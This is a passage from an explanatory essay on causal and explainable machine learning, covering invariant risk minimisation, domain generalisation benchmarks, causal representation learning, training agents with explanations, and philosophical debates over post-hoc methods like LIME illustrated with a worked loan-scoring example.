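Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments. But a network also outputs a confidence with each prediction, and the correct confidence for a prediction based on colour is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. The correct confidence for a prediction based on the digit is always 75%.

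Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment. Colour alone would give about 85% in training, so the network had presumably also memorised some examples. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. An ordinary network given the pictures in greyscale scored 73.0% in the test, so IRM had learned to mostly ignore colour, even though no one had specified colour as the feature to ignore.

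### How ordinary training caught up

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped develop IRM, compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to cope with new environments. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, holding out each environment in turn for testing. When they tuned every method equally carefully, none of the eight beat the average score of ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

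The results for IRM depended on how they chose settings such as λ:

| Data used to choose settings | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven, ordinary | All seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

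The scores for coloured digits are averages over all three environments, so they cannot be compared with the earlier 17.1%. IRM had a clear advantage on the digits only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment, which nobody has in practice. Choosing settings using more data from the training environments favours networks that rely on colour, which IRM is meant to prevent.

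Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of ordinary training partly to larger networks and partly to random changes to the training images, such as cropping them or altering their colours. If we recolour photographs at random, colour stops being a useful clue. Recolouring therefore also builds in an invariance, but one the engineer already knows about.

The coloured digits may also exaggerate the problem. Because a quarter of the labels are wrong, the digit can never predict them as well as colour does in training, but most cows are recognisable from their shape. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves noted that ordinary training, given data from enough environments, can find a rule that gets every label right in every environment, if one exists.

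*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 study in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training beat all recent methods on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests. But a rule with a low average error can still do badly in some environments. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of one rule that is wrong 30% of the time in every environment and another that is never wrong in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%, although the first would be safer in an unknown environment.

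A larger variety of data gives a more mixed picture. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ordinary training with eight newer methods, which did not include IRM:

| Task | Ordinary training | Best newer method | Training on the test environment |
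|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The rows for actions use video, sound and motion together. Dong and colleagues call the gains "marginal", which understates the eight-point improvement on motor faults. It is hard to know which method to use, because one that did very well on the kitchen videos came last on motor faults, behind ordinary training. Picking the best method after seeing the results makes the whole group look better than it is. The last column shows how much room for improvement remains.

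### Recovering hidden variables

IRM looks for features that predict one chosen label. Causal representation learning is more ambitious, because it tries to recover the causal variables behind the data. It usually assumes that hidden variables *c* produce the observations *x* through an unknown mixing function *g*:

*x* = *g*(*c*)

In pictures of a ball, *c* might be the ball's horizontal position and height, and *g* the process by which a camera turns them into thousands of pixels. We want to learn to undo *g* from the pixels alone.

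This is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose the position *c*₁ and the height *c*₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve. We can define two other variables,

*u*₁ = (*c*₁ + *c*₂) / √2

*u*₂ = (*c*₁ − *c*₂) / √2

which are also independent and follow that bell curve. A second mixing function could convert *u*₁ and *u*₂ back into position and height and then do what the camera does. It would produce exactly the same pictures equally often, so no number of pictures can tell us which pair of variables is the right one. Other rotations would work just as well, so infinitely many pairs fit.

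Data about changes can show which coordinates are causal. Suppose we have pairs of pictures taken before and after somebody moved the ball either vertically or horizontally. Each move changes only one of *c*₁ and *c*₂, but it changes both *u*₁ and *u*₂. If we assume that each move affects a single causal variable, we can reject *u*₁ and *u*₂. We still don't know which of the remaining coordinates is the height, or in what units, but this is usually harmless. Joshi and colleagues explain that such results typically require observations under several interventions on the hidden variables.

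The same idea applies to language models. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale.

Another option is to assume something about *g*, for example that the picture is the sum of a separate contribution from each object. The results are mathematically rigorous, but real data seldom fit the assumptions neatly. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) say in *From Observation to Insight* that causal representation learning has so far succeeded mostly on synthetic benchmarks.

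### Concepts that occupy several coordinates

Some networks represent each object in a picture with a block of numbers. Researchers can sometimes prove that training recovers each block as a whole, but not that it recovers the individual numbers. Two networks may then encode the same object differently, and a causal account of one network's blocks might not apply to the other's.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study constructive abstractions, in which each high-level variable depends on its own block of coordinates. They prove that a reversible re-encoding preserves every such abstraction if and only if it changes the numbers within each block separately and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates. We also have to keep track of where each block's coordinates end up.

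Their example of a re-encoding that fails has two variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, each 0 or 1 and each a block by itself. The new coordinates are *Y*₁, which is 1 when *X*₁ and *X*₂ differ (an operation called XOR), and *Y*₂, which equals *X*₂. Suppose we set *X*₁ to 0:

| *X*₁, *X*₂ before | *Y*₁, *Y*₂ before | *X*₁, *X*₂ after | *Y*₁, *Y*₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
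| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The intervention sets one variable to a constant in the old coordinates, but copies *Y*₂ into *Y*₁ in the new ones. We also need both new coordinates to compute *X*₁. The re-encoding loses no information, and the high-level model still correctly predicts the effects of interventions if we translate them. However, its variables no longer have separate places in the representation. The second circuit for the task with two pairs had the same problem.

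According to the theorem, researchers should intervene on whole blocks, because the individual numbers in a block may mean something different in another network. The theorem assumes they already know the blocks and the abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues also tried transferring interventions between autoencoders, networks that learn to encode data and reconstruct it from the code. They trained one reference network and ten others on synthetic data. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. In those four, transferred interventions had close to the intended effect, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012. The test was favourable because the networks' design matched the process that generated the data.

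### Learning from explanations

The methods described so far get causal information from differences between environments or from interventions. A teacher who already knows the causes could also explain them. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tests this approach on agents that learn by trial and error from rewards.

An agent enters a simulated room with four objects and has to pick the odd one out. One object might be the only green one, while every shape and texture appears twice, so the agent has to compare all four. During training, a program generates short explanations. Some describe the object in front of the agent, and others give the reason its choice was right or wrong. The agent learns to predict these explanations as an extra output, alongside its actions. It does not receive them as input, and it is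 tested without them.

Agents that learned to predict explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time in both two- and three-dimensional worlds. Agents without explanations partly learned the two-dimensional version, mainly when the odd one out differed in colour or position, and stayed near chance in three dimensions.

In a second experiment, the correct object in training had a unique colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents without explanations tended to choose by colour. When the explanations mentioned only one feature, agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

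The third experiment gave agents a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture. Only one of these features earned rewards in each episode. The agent had three trials to find out which, then a fourth, worth ten times as much, in which the wand no longer worked. To succeed, it had to intervene on an object and see whether choosing a unique object then brought a reward. The explanations here also named the right feature, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". Agents trained with these explanations learned to experiment and often succeeded in the final trial, while agents trained without them did not learn the task.

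The content of the explanations mattered. Explanations taken from unrelated rooms did not help, and those that did not reflect what the agent had just done helped much less than relevant ones. Training agents to reconstruct the whole image did not provide the same benefit, even though an image contains far more information than a sentence.

The training rewards in the second experiment did not favour colour, shape or texture, yet explanations about each of them worked. The agents adopted whichever feature the teacher mentioned, so a teacher with a mistaken theory could presumably pass it on just as effectively. Lampinen and colleagues generated the explanations with a program that had access to the correct answer, and they point out that people cannot provide such explanations in fields they don't understand.

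In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) later trained a language model with seven billion weights to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. They used six collections of conversations, and in all 18 combinations of collection and quality, training on ratings with explanations led to a lower test error than training on ratings alone. But some "explanations" made of random words also helped, as long as they shared vocabulary with the real ones. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making it harder for the model to memorise the ratings. The main comparison used new conversations from the same collections, so it does not show that the model had learned what causes a conversation to be good.

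Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough to make its Claude models behave well in unfamiliar situations. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was among the methods that worked best. In another post, Anthropic proposes that demonstrations can fall short because they are compatible with several principles and don't show which one the trainer had in mind. This explanation also fits the experiment with the coloured objects. Anthropic suggests training a model on documents that discuss the intended principles and the reasons for them before training it on demonstrations.

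### Systems that output mechanisms

All these methods still produce a predictor, and people have to look inside it to find out what it has learned. Posner and colleagues want systems that output the explanation itself. They argue that studying a predictor after training may not reveal the mechanisms, because it may never have learned them. They cite the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, as well as models trained on data from single cells. Researchers found that the internal workings of one such single-cell model reflected which genes tend to be active together, rather than which genes regulate others. Models of this kind also predicted the effects of interventions on genes no better than simpler methods did.

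Posner and colleagues call their proposal a mechanistic world model. It would have three parts:

- variables, each with a type such as position or mass,
- a library of mechanisms, each a rule that takes variables of certain types and gives the values of others, and
- a structure for each system, which says which mechanisms apply to which of its variables.

A rule for how two masses attract each other, for example, could apply to the Earth and the Moon or to the Sun and Mars without being relearned. Training would minimise prediction error plus two penalties, one for complicated variables and mechanisms and one for failing to reuse mechanisms across systems. This resembles Kitcher's account of explanation as deriving many facts from few patterns, but here the patterns are also supposed to support interventions.

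Nobody has built such a system in full. Posner and colleagues compare ten existing methods on six requirements, such as discovering variables, learning mechanisms and being able to scale up, and none meets more than four. Several have demonstrated individual parts:

- PoE-World uses language models to write small programs and combines them into a model of an environment. It needs symbolic inputs and has worked only in simple, game-like settings.
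- COMET learns a library of modules that compete to explain how objects move, and it can recombine them in a new environment. It handles only interactions between pairs of objects and is hard to scale up.
- SPARTAN learns which objects influence which others in a given situation, but not a library of reusable mechanisms.

Programs that search for equations already produce explanations that people can read, and they have rediscovered known laws of simple physical systems. But someone has to give them the right variables first. Finding such variables automatically is the goal of causal representation learning, which has succeeded mainly on synthetic data.

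Posner and colleagues concede that larger predictive models might acquire some of these abilities without special design. Comparing the two approaches would require tests in which researchers already know the true variables and mechanisms, so they can check what a system has found as well as what it predicts. Posner and colleagues say existing benchmarks don't yet do this adequately.

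## Simplified explanations and the people who use them

Even if engineers built a system that correctly described the mechanisms behind its decisions, few of the people affected could follow all of them. Someone who is denied a loan usually wants a sentence or two. An explanation that short leaves out most of what the system does and often describes the rest inaccurately. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether a good explanation has to suit the person who asks for it.

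### Explaining to somebody

Potochnik argues in *Scientific Explanation* that an explanation must depict what is responsible for the phenomenon it explains and must also be able to create understanding in its audience. She thinks most philosophers ignore the second requirement or treat it as secondary. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, adopts her view that explanations convey information about causal patterns, which are limited regularities that can have exceptions. A complicated system contains many of these patterns, and the asker's interests help determine which one to describe.

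The philosopher José Alberto Coffa took the opposite view. According to Salmon, whom Oleksowicz quotes, Coffa thought that an event's explanation is whatever brought the event about, and that this explanation exists whether or not anyone discovers or describes it. In this view, what people say or write is only a report of the explanation.

These views conflict less than they seem to. An applicant may want to know what to change to get a loan, while a regulator wants to know whether race affects the decisions. They need different facts about the same classifier, but whether a claim about its causes is true doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Fleisher accepts that an explanation suited to its audience can convey information about an objective one. The remaining dispute is whether suiting the audience improves the explanation itself or only the report of it. *A Communication-First Account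 of Explanation* (2025) favours Potochnik's side, because it finds that widely recognised virtues of explanations follow from treating them as communication.

How much physicists need to understand about a network depends on what it is used for. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) considers networks that only speed up a simulation physicists already trust. Their inner workings can stay largely opaque, provided that the networks reproduce the simulation's results and physicists know where they stop being valid. When a network is used to make a new discovery, physicists need to know how it reaches its output and how that relates to established physics.

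### A simple model of one decision

Post-hoc explanation means explaining a system's output afterwards, without changing the system. One influential method, LIME, explains a single decision by fitting a simple linear model that approximates the system's behavior on similar inputs.

Ben earns $40,000 a year, owes $40,000 and has one existing loan. A classifier gives him a score, and he needs 60 for approval. We can run the classifier but can't see its formula, which is

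*S* = *I* × (100 − *D*) / 50

where *I* is income and *D* is debt, both in thousands of dollars. The classifier also gives a score of 0 to anyone with more than five loans. Ben scores 40 × 60 / 50 = 48, so the lender turns him down. To explain this with LIME, we:

1. Invent applicants who resemble Ben. Here we use incomes of 30, 40 and 50, debts of 30, 40 and 50, and zero, one or two loans, which gives 27 combinations.
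2. Run the classifier on each of them and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the applicants who are most like Ben.
4. Find the linear formula that best fits the weighted scores.
5. Report how much each feature matters in that formula.

The result is

*S* ≈ 48 + 1.2(*I* − 40) − 0.8(*D* − 40)

The number of loans gets a weight of zero. For the 27 invented applicants, the linear formula is never wrong by more than two points and always gives the right decision. It does much worse further away:

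| Income | Debt | Loans | Classifier's score | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 50 | 40 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 30 | 1 | 70 | 68 |
| 80 | 80 | 1 | 32 | 64 |
| 50 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 60 |

Ben can correctly conclude that earning $10,000 more would get him the loan, but not that the number of loans never matters.

For photographs, LIME greys out parts of the picture instead of changing numbers. Fleisher describes a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background, which happened to appear with wolves in the training data. The engineers didn't need a precise account of the classifier to see that it would fail on other pictures.

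### Rationalisation or idealisation

Critics call such explanations rationalisations. In 2021 Babic and colleagues argued that post-hoc methods supply reasons that may be unrelated to how the system reached its prediction, and so give only "ersatz understanding". In the example, the classifier multiplies income by a number that depends on debt, whereas the linear formula adds separate contributions from income and debt. Cynthia Rudin recommends using models that people can understand from the start, since these are often about as accurate as models that people can't.

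Fleisher concedes that a LIME model computes something different from the classifier and sometimes gives a different output. If a simple model matched the classifier perfectly, nobody would need the classifier. But he denies that these differences prevent understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in similar ways.

One of his examples, taken from Potochnik, concerns vampire bats. A bat that fails to feed one night may get regurgitated blood from another bat. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a game in which pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to help each other. Bats that return help do better in the long run, so the behaviour spreads. The model assumes that bats interact only in pairs and belong to an infinite population that reproduces asexually, none of which is true. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution,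 but including them would make it harder to see the effect of returning favours.

Fleisher finds three benefits of idealisation in LIME. It makes the model simple enough to follow, it marks some features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, and it focuses on the pattern the user cares about. For example, Ben is more likely to want to know what would happen if his income rose modestly than if he took out five more loans.

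The comparison is weakest for the zeros. Strevens's account of idealisation relies on readers recognising the falsehood, and a physicist knows that gas molecules do collide. Ben lacks that kind of background knowledge, so he can't tell whether a zero means that the number of loans never matters or only that it doesn't matter for people like him. The lender could solve this by stating which cases the formula covers.

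Fleisher also holds that people are owed true reasons for decisions about them. If a lender cites low income, income must have driven the decision. He admits that current methods often lack good support. LIME and a similar method called SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most, and people can design inputs or models to make some methods misleading. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, finds that leading methods that rank features or offer counterfactuals can fail as idealisations, and suggests remedies.

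Fleisher's defence works if LIME is meant to explain how Ben's score depends on small changes to his application. LIME changes the inputs and reruns the classifier, so its evidence comes from interventions, and anyone with access to the classifier can test LIME's formula on more cases. The formula doesn't explain how the classifier calculates the score, and it would mislead an engineer who used it to repair the code. The critics are right about that use of LIME, but a formula that misdescribes the calculation can still give Ben correct answers to his what-if questions.

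### Rules that answer what-if questions

Buijsman's *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (2022) uses Woodward's interventionist account to define an explanation of an algorithm's output. Let *b* be the algorithm and *x*₁ the actual input. An explanation needs a generalisation *G* that roughly matches *b*'s output for *x*₁ and for at least one other input, *x*₂, for which *b* gives a different output. How close the match must be depends on the accuracy we choose.

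Ben's linear formula meets this definition, but a bar chart showing only that income mattered more than debt doesn't, because he couldn't use it to work out his score at another income. For the same reason, Buijsman excludes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the output. These maps can still reveal that a classifier is relying on the wrong part of a picture.

A single counterfactual is not enough either. Buijsman describes a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a classifier labelled "banana". The classifier got it right when the shovel was red or blue. We learn little from this one picture unless we can guess a rule that connects the two cases. The method LORE gives a rule for the actual decision and separate counterfactuals. For example, it might report that a young clerk with an income of 800 and no car doesn't get a loan, but would get one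 with an income above 900. We still don't know what the decision would be for incomes between 800 and 900.

By Buijsman's definition, a table listing every input and output would be an explanation, though not a good one. He addresses this partly by asking for more abstract variables. One variable is more abstract than another if its actual value follows from the other's but not the reverse. For example, "the picture is mostly yellow" follows from a full list of pixel colours, and it would explain the label "banana" better than the list because it covers many more pictures. But it also makes a stronger claim, which we would have to check using pictures of other yellow things.

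Abstraction needs a limit, or we could explain Sophie's pecking by a variable that covers red chips, food and tickling. Buijsman takes this limit from the philosopher Thomas Blanchard, who wants variables to be specific as well as abstract. We can keep the chip red and add or remove food without affecting whether she pecks, so food doesn't belong in the explanation. We can't vary shades of red separately in this way, because a chip can't be scarlet and maroon at once. "Red" is therefore specific enough, while still more abstract than "scarlet". This gives a usable answer to Franklin-Hall's objection, at least where we can vary the merged factors separately.

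Buijsman also counts an explanation as deeper if it covers more algorithms. One classifier recognised tench by the fingers in the picture, because anglers usually hold up the fish they catch. "The network relied on something that went with the right answer in its training data" explains this mistake and many others. Hitchcock and Woodward would normally call this scope rather than depth, but here the other algorithms include versions of the same network trained on different pictures. The broader explanation therefore also answers a what-if question about this network, which is what it would have learned from photographs of tench without fingers. Covering unrelated algorithms wouldn't add depth, and Buijsman leaves open how to decide which algorithms are relevant.

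### Whether explanations help people predict a system

Buijsman cites several experiments from 2009 to 2021 in support of rules. In two studies by Lim and others, people predicted a system's behaviour most accurately when they had seen the rules behind its outputs. Van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples, using a system that advised on insulin doses. People who saw two contrasting examples for each decision were no better at identifying the important factor or predicting the system's advice than people who saw no explanation.

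A typical rule stated that the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had drunk at most one unit of alcohol. People who saw such rules were significantly better at identifying the important factor but no better at predicting the advice, so the rules did only half of what Buijsman would want. The researchers suspected that the rules were too narrow, since each applied to a single decision. This explanation would fit Buijsman's account, but testing it would require comparing narrow rules with broader ones.

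Narrow explanations can also encourage people to guess at broader rules. When Chromik and colleagues showed people several explanations of individual decisions, made with a method related to SHAP, people generalised from them, usually incorrectly. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that people struggled to generalise from saliency maps too. In both cases, people could read an accurate explanation of one decision and still misunderstand the system.

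People who can predict a system's output may also be unable to correct it. Ben could learn to predict his score perfectly without knowing whether it was a good estimate of his chance of repaying. Buijsman therefore suggests also testing whether people act on a system's output only when it is right.

### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists also use networks to understand the phenomena the networks predict. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main limit on this understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

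She compares networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from healthy moles in photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so they can use the network to help explain why a patient needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records more accurately than competing models, but in many cases nobody knows why the patterns it uses are associated with disease. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the tests revealed little about who was ill. The network may therefore have been relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

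Sullivan concludes that the neural network Deep Patient can show how something is possible and suggest hypotheses, but can't yet explain why people become ill. Researchers could strengthen the link between the model and the causes of illness with clinical trials or long-term studies of patients, without working out every detail of the network.

The comparison makes a good case that the link matters, but not that opacity is unimportant. Räz and Beisbart reply that an opaque network can give some understanding of a subject by predicting accurately and revealing connections. But to explain why something happens, they argue, we also have to know whether the network is right for the right reasons, which requires knowing something about the network. The diabetes example supports them, because the developers' suspicion about the link was also about what the network was using. Sullivan does require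 a general idea of how a network works, and thinks saliency maps can help provide it. Räz and Beisbart answer that each map describes the network's behaviour only around one picture. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that when mistakes would be more harmful, scientists need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency.

Transparency alone wouldn't show whether a model reaches its answers in the way that the world produces the outcomes. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider a scientist who has a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it. We check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check compares the model's process with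 the world's. Oh and Jin argue that this gap remains even if both matches are perfect, and that it affects detailed accounts of a network's circuits as much as it affects LIME.

Ana's lender is an extreme example. Anyone could read its formula, and its scores matched its records perfectly, yet postcode had no effect on repayment.

Oh and Jin mean reliability in the population where scientists have tested the model. A model that kept predicting correctly after every relevant intervention would be much better evidence about causes, as Richens and Everitt's theorems suggest. But to test for this, scientists would have to intervene on the phenomenon or already have a good theory of it, and Oh and Jin list both among the kinds of outside evidence that could close the gap. Without such evidence, they don't think a feature picked out by a faithful explanation should count even as a serious hypothesis,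 because it may be an accident of the training data. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic about what scientists can learn from these methods, citing biomedical research in which they led to new hypotheses, but it too requires rigorous empirical tests.
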